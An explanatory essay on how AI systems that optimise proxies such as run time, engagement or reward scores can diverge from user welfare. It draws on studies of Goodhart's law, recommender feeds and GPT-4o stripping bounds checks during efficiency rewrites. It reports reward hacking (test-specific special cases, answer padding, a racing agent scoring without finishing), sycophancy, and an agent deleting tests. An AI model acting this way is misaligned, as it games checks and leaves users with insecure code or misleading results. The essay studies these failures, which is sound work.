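# Intended versus actual impact in AI systems that optimise measurable metrics at the expense of user welfare

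## What intended and actual impact mean

The intended impact of an AI system is the good that its designers hoped it would do for people. Its actual impact is whatever changes once people use it. Developers steer these systems using metrics that a computer can record, such as how fast a program runs, how much memory it takes, how often people approve of an answer, or how long they stay on a site. These metrics can keep improving even when the actual impact differs from the intended one, and the system's users may end up worse off.

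Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o ten programs that had passed security reviews and had it rework each one over ten rounds. The prompts for efficiency asked for better performance with the same functionality, and none of those printed in the paper mentions security. In the first round, GPT-4o removed the bounds checking from a function written to set aside memory safely. Bounds checking stops a program if it tries to read or write outside the block of memory it may use. Without it, an attacker who sends an unexpectedly long input may be able to read or overwrite neighbouring data.

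A team might ask for a faster program, get one, and lose a check that kept attackers out. The speed-up in this example is an assumption, because the study counted security flaws and reported no run times. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a similar gap in four models newer than GPT-4o. They solved 83 to 95 percent of coding tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw in question.

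### Five terms, applied to one program

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | What the designers wanted the system to achieve for people, as far as they stated it | A program that responds sooner and otherwise behaves as before |
| Metric | The number by which the team trains, selects or judges the system | Run time on a test machine, which falls by half, say |
| Proxy | A metric that stands in for something harder to measure | Run time as a stand-in for how long users wait. If a slow network causes most of the wait, users hardly notice the change |
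| Actual impact | What changes in the world because of the deployed system, measured or not | Slightly shorter waits, less electricity, and a way in for attackers |
| User welfare | How well users fare, judged by their considered preferences or by outcomes such as health, security and well-being | A little better until somebody finds the hole, then possibly much worse |

The team could have picked a measure other than run time. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) lists nine dimensions of program performance, including response time, work done per second, memory, energy and the size of the finished program. Improving one can worsen another. For instance, a program that stores results for reuse runs faster but uses more memory.

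Designers have understandable reasons for using proxies. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that people have to choose a measure with limited time and resources, and that the outcomes they care about may be years away. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but they cannot. Designers also choose proxies for convenience. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a score of a scientist's research output, which was shaped largely by the citation data that was available.

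Actual impact is the broadest of the five terms because it includes changes that no team intended. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning some to stop for fourteen days and the rest, as a comparison group, for one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, yet the fourteen-day group became less lonely than the comparison group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), and met more people in person. Some wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. Emotional state and time spent working did not change significantly.

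The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About a quarter of the comparison group dropped out before the last survey of the two weeks, compared with a seventh of the others. Still, a count of completed tasks would not show whether loneliness had risen or fallen.

### Proxy failure and omitted goals

A divergence occurs when the metric improves but performance on the intended objective, or on another goal the designers meant to keep, gets worse. Divergences arise in two ways, which need different fixes.

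A proxy failure occurs when a metric stops tracking what it stood for. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) uses the term and gives schools as an example. Once test scores become the target, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores no longer indicate a good education. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes a case closer to AI, in which Google treated the hours people spent watching YouTube as a sign of how happy they were with the videos. Watching time is a form of engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, time spent, messages sent or return visits. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, this gave conspiracy theories an advantage, because viewers who come to believe that other media lie to them keep watching YouTube. Hours would then rise with no matching gain for the viewer. Chaslot's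 account describes an incentive, and Thomas gives no measurement of how viewers fared.

An omitted goal is different because the metric is accurate. The program without its bounds check really is faster, but the metric did not include security. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example of the same problem, in which an AI agent told to clean up a project's files deletes the tests along with the clutter. The project looks tidier, but its developers have lost their means of noticing when something breaks.

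To keep the bounds check, the team needed a second measure or a rule that nobody removes a check without review, because more accurate timing would not have protected it. With watching time, the measure itself needs replacing or correcting.

Which of the two a case counts as depends on what the designers said they wanted. If the team had asked for "better" code and measured that by run time, the same missing check would count as a proxy failure, because run time would have stopped tracking quality. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a term that covers both situations, calling a test "sound" for a goal when every output that passes the test also meets the goal. Speed tests plus tests of ordinary behaviour are not sound for the goal "fast and safe", because the version without the check can pass them all.

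Proxies can still be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is too sweeping if taken as a rule without exceptions.

### Trade-offs, bugs, misuse and reward hacking

Programmers sometimes remove safety checks on purpose. Swift and Julia check every access to an array (a numbered list of values) by default, which slows programs down. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes how programmers who want that speed back turn off the checks for a whole loop or program, which also removes the safety guarantee. A team that does this after weighing the risk has made a trade-off. Its users may still be worse off, so the decision can be bad, but the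 team has not lost anything it meant to keep.

A drawback is a trade-off only if somebody responsible knew about it and accepted it, and written records often leave this unclear. Peng and colleagues examined 2,260 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) meant to improve performance, half by AI agents and half by people. The proposals rarely quantified the relevant trade-offs, and only about half of those with any supporting evidence included a performance figure. An outsider reading such a proposal may be unable to tell whether anyone had considered a drawback.

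Making a program faster does not always require giving up the protection its checks provide. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) presents a tool that produces two versions of a loop, one with checks and one without. The version without checks runs only when conditions worked out beforehand guarantee that every check would succeed; otherwise the version with checks runs. Where a tool like this works, deleting the checks outright gives up protection unnecessarily, because the tool could have provided the speed while keeping the checks for the cases that need them.

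An ordinary bug is a mistake that pursuing the metric did not cause. A programmer who types "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" can create the same kind of security flaw as GPT-4o did, without trying to reduce run time. In practice, ordinary bugs are hard to separate from flaws caused by pursuing the metric. GPT-4o introduced 38 flaws even when Shukla and colleagues asked it to improve security, compared with 124 when they asked it to improve efficiency. Some of those 124 would presumably have appeared whatever the prompt.

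Misuse is harm that a third party deliberately causes with a system. If an attacker later breaks in through the unguarded function, the break-in is misuse, but the divergence between intended and actual impact happened earlier, when the function lost its check.

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that does not do the task. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes it among coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software on their own. An agent may learn to pass the tests without preserving what the program does, for instance by writing special cases for the inputs that the tests contain. A program that looks up stored answers to twenty test questions is very fast but computes nothing. The program without its bounds check, by contrast, still does its job and runs faster. When a hacked program reaches users, the result is also a proxy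 failure, because the program's score no longer tracks the task. But many divergences between intended and actual impact involve no hack; a video feed that keeps people watching, for example, does what its designers set it to do.

### Three readings of user welfare

Whether a system leaves its users worse off depends on how one judges their welfare. One reading goes by what people choose. Another goes by what they say they want on reflection, and a third by how they fare on outcome measures such as health, security or loneliness. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) traces part of this dispute, whether a recommender system should serve people's choices or their benefit, back to welfare economics. (A recommender system is a program that selects what to show each user.)

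Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, built a small model of how choice and reflection come apart. Each item has an enrichment value *u*, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value *v*, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest score

λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on enrichment. Suppose a documentary has *u* = 8 and *v* = 2, and a short clip has *u* = 3 and *v* = 9. With λ at 0.3 the documentary scores 3.8 and the clip 7.2, so the user watches the clip. Anwar and colleagues assume that people put more weight on enrichment when they rate things than when they choose them. At λ = 0.7 the documentary scores 6.2 and the clip 4.8, and the order flips. A company that logs only choices would conclude that this person prefers clips.

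Recommending whatever people admire also has a problem, because they may never watch it. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

Outcome measures do not rely on users' choices or stated wishes, but someone must decide which outcomes count. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that there is little consensus on how to define well-being.

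*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment on social media in which all three readings differ. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on social media, web browsers and YouTube. Judged by choice, these people valued the apps a great deal, since they used them for roughly two and a half hours a day. On reflection, more than half thought they used their phones too much, and about 40 percent wished to cut back by more than a fifth. When some of them got a tool for setting their own time limits, 89 percent used it, and they were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks. From these results the researchers estimated that people would use the apps 31 percent less without self-control problems.

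The outcome measures changed much less. Another group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they used the apps 56 minutes less a day. Their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety showed no significant change. So the same apps look valuable on the first reading, overused by about a third on the second, and nearly neutral on the third. The survey captured the effects of at most six weeks of reduced use, and a longer period might have shown more. Allcott and colleagues see no contradiction, since people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. Anyone who claims that a system harms its users therefore needs to specify which reading they are using.

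### Reward signals and A/B tests

A metric can shape an AI system while developers train it, and again when a company decides which version to release.

During training, the metric is a reward signal, a score used to make some of a model's outputs more likely than others. Commonly, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person marks the better one. Developers collect many of these judgements and train a second model to predict them, so that it can score new answers without a person. They then train the language model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Chang observes that if the judges favour agreement and reassurance over correction, the model can become sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests.

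Developers typically collect these preferences from single conversations, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their month-long trial, participants at first rated warm, friendship-seeking versions of a model 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions with the opposite manner. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Ratings from first meetings would therefore have overstated how engaging people later found the warm manner.

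In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two groups, gives one group the current version of a product and the other a new version, and compares the groups on a metric such as messages sent per user. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. The company usually wants an answer within days or weeks, but the measure it ultimately cares about, sometimes called the north star metric, changes slowly.

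*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) proposes judging short-term metrics by how sensitive they are to change and whether they move in the same direction as the long-term "north star" metric. In its 1,000 simulated experiments, the short-term metric fell significantly in 240, and in 203 of those the north star showed no significant change. A team that waits for the long-term metric may therefore learn very little, but acting sooner means relying on a proxy.

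Guardrail metrics and holdout groups make A/B tests safer. A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not get worse while the team improves the main one. For the program in the opening example, it could be the number of flaws that a security scanner finds. A holdout group is a set of users who stay on the old version for months, which gives slow effects time to appear.

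## Why optimising an incomplete measure can do harm

### Goodhart's law and four ways it comes about

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains why this happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

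Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score equals the goal plus some random error, so picking the highest score partly means picking a large error. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a model on a benchmark and releases the top scorer. True ability varies between versions with a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck on the test adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. The winner will typically score about 12.5 points above average. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the real share of such a gain as the square of the correlation between score and ability, which is 0.64 here. So about 8 of the points are ability and 4.5 are luck. The company will overestimate its model, but it has still picked a better one than average.

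Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which people first saw that the measure correlated with the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions an AI agent that learned to play a racing video game and achieved a high score without completing the course. High scores presumably correlate with finishing the race when people play normally, but the agent had found a way of playing in which that correlation fails.

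In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, evaluation scores tend to rise with the length of a chatbot's answers (Wang and Huang, 2026, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*). Perhaps this is because longer answers often contain more information, but padding adds length without information. A model that learns to pad its answers to raise its score will produce longer answers that are no better.

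In adversarial Goodhart, other people or AI systems with their own goals react to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a version in which people alter a predictive model's inputs to get a more favourable decision. For instance, if a bank uses such a model to decide on loans, applicants may learn which answers raise their score and give those answers without becoming more likely to repay.

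These mechanisms mostly explain why proxies fail. Explaining harm to a goal the measure omits, such as the security of the program that lost its bounds check, requires looking at what was used up to improve the measure.

### How a metric starves what it leaves out

Suppose a team has ten units of effort to divide between a program's speed *s* and its security *c*. The program's value to users is √*s* + √*c*, so the first units spent on either add more value than later ones. The team's metric measures only *s*.

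| Speed *s* (the metric) | Security *c* | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Until *s* reaches 5, each unit that the team moves from security to speed helps users more than it hurts them. After that, each unit hurts them more than it helps, but the metric keeps rising exactly as before. At *s* = 9, users are no better off than they were at the start. Moving the last unit lowers their welfare by 0.84, nearly twice what they had gained by *s* = 5. A team that began with five units on each would harm users with the first unit it moved to speed.

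*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this situation. A person values *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person cannot list everything that matters, so they give an AI system (the "robot") a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, pushing the proxy towards its maximum.

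Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. If some security remained in that state, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free resources without affecting the proxy, and spend those resources on speed. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

That isn't necessarily a disaster, since a floor may be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which true value is certain to fall below any given level. One condition is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Mathematically, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.) The other is that at least one attribute left out of the measure can fall far enough to bring true value below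 that level. In the table, security cannot go below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorems with a simulated recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric. As the system optimises the metric, true value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The formulas in the simulation are invented, so it shows how the model behaves but is not evidence about real feeds.

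They analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy does not include, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. This can be very restrictive. In the table, a team that starts with one unit on speed and nine on security has no spare effort, so it could not improve speed at all. If it had been using only eight units, one on speed and seven on security, it could put the two spare units into speed and raise the value from 3.65 to 4.38. It is also hard to make a robot protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

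The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy as the work goes on. This alone guarantees nothing, because a careless robot might wreck an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a robot that wastes nothing, and lowers security only as far as the extra speed requires. The person then names the attributes that matter most at the margin. In the table, that means speed until *s* reaches 5, at which point the person should stop the work or change the metric. The robot must also work slowly enough for the person to react in time. Together, the two remedies lead in theory to the best possible state.

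### When the result is worse than doing nothing

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first of these theorems but thinks that its compactness condition does not match the cases in which a proxy does harm. The condition can hold when the proxy does no damage. In one of his examples, optimising a single attribute raises total value from 4 to about 4.25, because the neglected attribute reaches its minimum before its losses cancel the gains. The condition also excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, yet a proxy can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

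He proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all unmentioned attributes to their floors, so it cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

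Both conditions hold for the team that starts at *s* = 1 and *c* = 9, since its present program is worth 4.00 and a program with no security is worth at most 3.16. Only Minimal Balance holds for a team that has been putting just two units each into speed and security. Its program is worth 2.83, and devoting all ten units to speed would raise the value to 3.16, which is an improvement but still far below the possible 4.47.

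The team in the table loses 1.31, the difference between 4.47 and 3.16. Neth compares this kind of loss with the resources needed to find out what is truly valuable and pursue it directly. For this team, doing so is worthwhile if those resources are worth less than 1.31 in the same units.

Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is often some reason for the way things are. This seems right for a program that has passed a security review, since somebody put the checks there on purpose and users depend on them. The argument is weaker where the present arrangement is poor or accidental. His results also cover only where optimisation leads in the long run, so they don't indicate how soon the losses begin.

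Neth doubts that revising the proxy solves the problem. To know which attribute matters most at the margin, the person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and people use proxies because they cannot do that. He sees more promise in the modest rule of optimising the best available proxy and stopping if things start getting worse. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that may be difficult to tell, because harm can appear late or have an unrelated cause. A guardrail metric is a practical form of the rule for losses that a team can measure.

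### Why engagement cannot tell liking from compulsion

A platform might try to avoid incomplete lists by inferring what users want from their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can fail even if the platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

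In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and what the considered side prefers counts as what the user really wants. The user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one, the considered side still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item triggers an impulse to see another, whatever the considered side wants. The researchers call this pull "moreishness". Each item that the considered side wants has an average value *v*, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

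A session therefore has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per item. In the second the user has had enough but keeps going on impulse. This part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and the user loses *W* on each. Adding the parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and that the platform tries out two changes to its feed:

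| Version of the feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More that users want to see | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

An A/B test on session length would show a 60 percent increase for both changes, even though one makes users better off and the other removes more than half of their benefit. If the platform continues in the moreish direction, sessions grow to ten items when *p* reaches five sixths, and the net benefit falls to zero. The platform would see engagement climb steadily up to that point, but if *p* rose any further, the user's considered side would decide to stay away altogether.

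Engagement can be misleading even without moreishness, when content takes longer to deliver what the user came for, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short one. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising user welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Whether engagement is a good proxy therefore depends on the platform's content.

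The model can understate harm because it assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and so never visit at an expected loss. Someone who underestimates the pull of the feed would keep coming back and could end up worse off overall. The model can also overstate harm, because it treats every item seen on impulse as worthless once the considered side is done, when some of those items may well be enjoyable.

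The problem doesn't require inner conflict either. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what is best for them from two recommended items. Most of these users like popular items and mildly dislike niche ones, while a small minority love the niche ones. Engagement records only whether a user picks something, not how much they like it, so a platform that maximises it shows everyone popular items. The paper compares this with offering a mixture and continuing to offer niche items to users who respond well. For a platform that gives considerable weight to the future, this alternative reduced engagement by 0.12 percent and raised average user benefit by 53.4 percent.

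The second number depends on an assumption Besbes and colleagues make: the rarer the niche fans are, the more each of them gains. A tiny group therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase. Still, the example shows that a small sacrifice in the metric can sometimes avoid a large loss in user welfare.

### When a proxy does little harm

How much a proxy's errors matter depends largely on how often they are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies selecting the options with the highest scores when each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that high scores still reflect real quality. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are uncommon but not negligible, the very top scores mostly belong to options with huge errors.

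How far a score can be optimised before it stops being useful depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. If its errors follow a bell curve, then by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, one can pick the best of tens of billions of options before the score loses its use. If the errors are heavy-tailed, selecting anything narrower than the top 14 percent may already be counterproductive.

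A score can stop separating the best options from one another and still do no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law "benign" when this happens but the goal keeps improving as the score rises. The benchmark example is benign because its noise follows a bell curve and varies less than ability does.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar divide for language models. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the reward signal's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, relaxing this penalty can, in theory, improve the answers without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an extremely high reward without giving better answers than it did before training. The researchers examined two public reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Both looked light-tailed, although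 one test on random text was ambiguous.

This is only mildly reassuring, because Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are related to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst options have the largest errors, and the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. Omitting a goal from the metric automatically creates such a relationship. In the speed and security example, every unit that raises the metric also removes a unit of something the metric ignores.

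Some errors in a reward signal are useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training shifts a simplified language model towards answers with a high reward. The model can get stuck on mediocre answers that it already gives often, because it has few chances to discover better ones. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre answers low can therefore speed up learning. Errors about answers that the model almost never gives have hardly any effect. Comparing a proxy with the truth, answer by answer, is thus not enough to predict how much harm the proxy will do.

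### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The theorems about omitted goals apply only when resources are limited, and Wang and Huang argue that they always are, because every computation has a finite budget. They borrow a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards the tasks that an employer can measure. Wang and Huang conclude that any AI system optimised under an incomplete evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses.

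"Too little" here means less than the ideal amount. Users may still be better off than before, because the budget can grow. Suppose better tools give the team twenty units of effort instead of ten, and it spends sixteen on speed and four on security. The value is 6.00, which is less than the 6.32 from an even split but well above 4.47, the most that ten units could achieve. Such progress may hide the neglect of security for a long time.

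A limit also forces a sacrifice only once it is reached. For example, skipping only the bounds checks that are certain to succeed makes a program faster without making it less secure. Many programs probably have some such slack. A user's day has much less, since an hour spent on a feed can't be spent on something else. Whether the user loses out then depends on how valuable that hour would otherwise have been.

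Wang and Huang also argue that AI agents become harder to test thoroughly as they use more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If a team's testing budget only doubles when its number of tools doubles, its tests will cover a shrinking share of these interactions. However, this argument treats every interaction as equally important. A team that tests the dangerous ones first could do much better than the share suggests.

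The other large assumption in the theorems is strong optimisation, meaning that a system pushes its metric to the maximum or arbitrarily high. Real training stops well before that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained systems do not fully achieve even the objective their developers wrote down. Developers also limit optimisation deliberately, for example by penalising drift from the original model, and they can stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the point at which true performance starts to fall, though stopping early can mean giving up some improvement.

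*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will cause a catastrophe. With its capabilities limited to the right degree, a system pursuing the same objective produces something valuable. Incompetent systems are safe in the paper's model because doing great damage takes skill. The paper also observes that most reward hacking in earlier research was harmless.

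Limited capability is a poor safeguard when developers are working to remove the limits. A proxy that worked well for one system may fail for its successor, so it needs testing under the optimisation pressure it will face, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends. Only the catastrophic results require extreme optimisation. In the table, users start to become worse off once *s* passes 5, halfway to the maximum. Experiments with reward models have found the same pattern of a rise followed by a fall.

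None of this shows how often divergence happens. Karwowski and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimised the proxy to varying degrees. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. They call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", which is fair for those worlds. But the percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for chatbots or video feeds.

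Majka and El-Mhamdi want researchers to find out how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications. Goals that a metric omits need similar study. A proof can show that security must suffer if effort is scarce and the metric ignores security, but someone has to inspect a particular program's code before and after the optimisation to learn whether it has become less secure.

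## AI code optimisation: speed, memory and lost security checks

Making computers faster has weakened their security before. Many processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast internal memory. In January 2018 researchers announced two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that use such traces to read passwords and other secrets. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run, can also weaken security. A programmer may write code to overwrite a password in memory after its last use, but the compiler may delete that step because the program never reads the memory again and runs slightly faster without it. In 2009 a compiler removed a safety check from part of the Linux operating system after treating it as unnecessary,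 and attackers could use the gap to take control of the machine. Programs whose passwords leaked in these ways still produced correct results, so ordinary tests would not have detected the leaks.

### Ten secure programs and four kinds of request

Shukla and colleagues looked for a similar effect when a language model does the optimising. They started with ten secure programs in C and Java that did jobs such as storing passwords, checking permissions and processing network packets. They had GPT-4o rework each program using four kinds of prompt, for efficiency, new features, better security or simply better code. They ran ten rounds with each kind of prompt, producing 400 versions, and each later round started from the previous round's output.

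| What the prompt asked for | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or lower memory use | 37 | 41 | 29 | 17 | 124 |
| New features | 29 | 53 | 47 | 29 | 158 |
| Better security | 7 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 38 |
| "Better" code, with no aim given | 14 | 19 | 21 | 13 | 67 |

Feature prompts led to the most flaws overall, perhaps because new features add code that can contain mistakes. Flaws did tend to increase as programs became more complex. But the speed and memory prompts led to the highest number of critical flaws, which made up 30 percent of the flaws from those prompts, compared with 18 to 21 percent for the other prompts.

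When the prompts asked vaguely for better code, without any instruction to save time or memory, GPT-4o rewrote the same programs just as many times but introduced about half as many flaws as it did under the efficiency prompts. The types of flaw differed too. Going by the paper's percentages, about 53 of the flaws under the efficiency prompts concerned memory safety, compared with 13 under the vague prompts and 20 under the feature prompts. The request for efficiency therefore probably caused some of the flaws, beyond those that repeated rewriting would have caused anyway.

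The function that lost its bounds check in the first round kept getting worse. By round three it was reusing blocks of memory unsafely. In round five GPT-4o added fixed storage areas where tasks running at the same time could overwrite each other's data. In round seven it added a custom memory pool. A pool can save time because the program asks the operating system for memory less often, but this one let the program keep using blocks after releasing them. An attacker who gets data into a released block may be able to control what the program does next. By round ten the code was calculating memory addresses in complicated ways that risked writing past the end of a block.

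The study found that code became less secure when AI systems were told to optimise it, but it did not record run time or memory use. Some of the changes may therefore have made programs less safe without making them faster.

The paper's most prominent figure, a 37.6 percent rise in critical flaws after five rounds, is also hard to interpret. It appears in the abstract but in none of the tables, and its baseline is unclear because the starting programs had no known flaws.

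The researchers left out human review to see what a model does on its own. A developer who read the first round's output might well have put the bounds check back. The researchers recommend that a person review the code after at most three rounds. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are much better at programming.

Models that are better at programming do not necessarily write safer code. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some requests put performance, convenience or compatibility ahead of security, for example by asking for code that does not verify a server's identity. About 52 percent of the answers to these requests were vulnerable, compared with 66 percent for vague requests, so models may write somewhat safer code when the conflict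 is explicit. Adding security advice to the conflicting requests helped only a little, because in up to 19 percent of cases it turned a secure answer into a vulnerable one. However, the models were writing new code, which is a different task from repeatedly optimising code that is already secure.

### Why a security scanner missed the damage

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) came closer to repeating the original experiment. They had each model rework 24 short Python and Java programs ten times under each of four similar kinds of prompt, producing 96 chains of revisions per model. Semgrep, a scanner that checks code without running it, found more flaws at the end than at the start in 43.7 percent of GPT-4o's chains, or about 42.

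In this study, performance prompts increased the number of flaws in 38.2 percent of chains, less often than feature prompts (52.8 percent) or vague ones (44.5 percent) but more often than security prompts (28.6 percent). These rates do not correspond to whole numbers out of 24 chains, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The choice of languages may explain why the results differ from those of Shukla and colleagues. C leaves bounds checks to the programmer, whereas Python and Java do them automatically, so a model can't simply delete them from Python or Java code to save time.

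Chen and colleagues also ran 96 chains on each of three other models. The share that ended with more flaws of critical or high severity was 10.5 percent for GPT-5-Nano (about ten chains), 6.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about six) and 4.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3 (about four). These figures don't show that the three models are safer than GPT-4o, because its 43.7 percent also included less severe flaws.

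One remedy is to scan the code after every round and reject any version with new flaws. Chen and colleagues tested such a gate on GPT-5-Nano. The accepted code had no new flaws that the scanner could detect, because the gate rejected every version that did. To find damage the scanner missed, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, count security weaknesses such as missing checks before and after the ten rounds. They call an increase in this count latent degradation.

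| Protection | Chains with latent degradation | Number, if there were 96 chains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12 |
| Scanner | 20.8% | 20 |
| Functional tests | 22.9% | 22 |
| Functional tests and scanner | 12.5% | 12 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 2.1% | 2 |

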